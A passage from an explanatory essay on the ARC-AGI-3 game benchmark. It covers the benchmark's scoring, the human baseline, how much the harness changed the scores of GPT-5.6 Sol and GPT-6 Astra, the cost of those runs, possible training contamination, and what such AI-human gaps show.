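They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Each game has at least six levels, which combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways. The foundation published 25 games and kept two more sets of 55 games private, one for official tests and one for a competition.

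*Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, describes scoring that applies a quadratic penalty for using more actions than people do and gives later levels more weight. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it. This builds Chollet's idea into the score, because an agent that finds the answer by trying everything gets very little credit.

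About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. It excludes those who gave up, so a typical person would score below 100% over the whole set.

In March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If a low score shows a lack of ability, they almost completely lacked the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. But some of the later improvement came from changing the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all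 six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
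| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning did, but the model also mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% with the standard harness. Many news reports compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW, which had also published the comparison, corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

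In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the model needed an adapted harness to do so. Faisal also reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

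The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. For comparing a model with people, the adapted harness seems more reasonable, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

### What the models showed by closing the gap

GPT-6 Astra's result is much stronger evidence of a general ability than a high Atari score. The official games were private, and the model had no instructions and could not practise each game for years. With the adapted harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation it had made up, which an agent that had only found a lucky route would not have needed to do.

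Astra is more efficient than people by number of moves, but there are two reasons to doubt how efficient its learning was. The score counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score. Astra was also much more expensive than people. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

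The other doubt is that high scores may partly reflect practice before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that models had trained on material from the foundation's two earlier static-puzzle tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, correctly matched numbers to the colours used in those puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The paper warns that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, so that little in a private test would be new to their models. Developers could do the same with small grid games. If Astra was trained this way, part of its skill came from practice, but it would still have had to work out the rules of each private game.

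ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which many real problems lack. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. These objections don't make the result less impressive as a test of learning unfamiliar games, which the models had failed at in March.

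### How long a gap lasts

The size of a gap is a poor predictor of how long it will last. On the foundation's first test, from 2019, AI systems stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, they started below 1% and passed 60% with the standard harness within six months.

Once a model understood a game, it usually needed about as many actions as a person, or fewer. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve.

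A gap between AI and human scores applies only to the models tested, the harness used, and the date of the test. AI GameStore's 8.5% is a result for models from 2025, so it can't be quoted as the level of AI in December 2026 unless someone runs the current models on the same games. Those models might still do badly, since success at turn-based puzzles doesn't guarantee success at games that need timing.

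To show that a gap reflects a lasting limit, researchers need to find it again with newer models and better harnesses, and explain why the method can't overcome it. DQN's score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge was explained by its dependence on finding rewards. MuZero's result four years later supported this explanation, since it was a far stronger agent with the same dependence and also scored zero. But Go-Explore had already beaten human experts at the game, so the limit applied to one way of learning rather than to AI in general.
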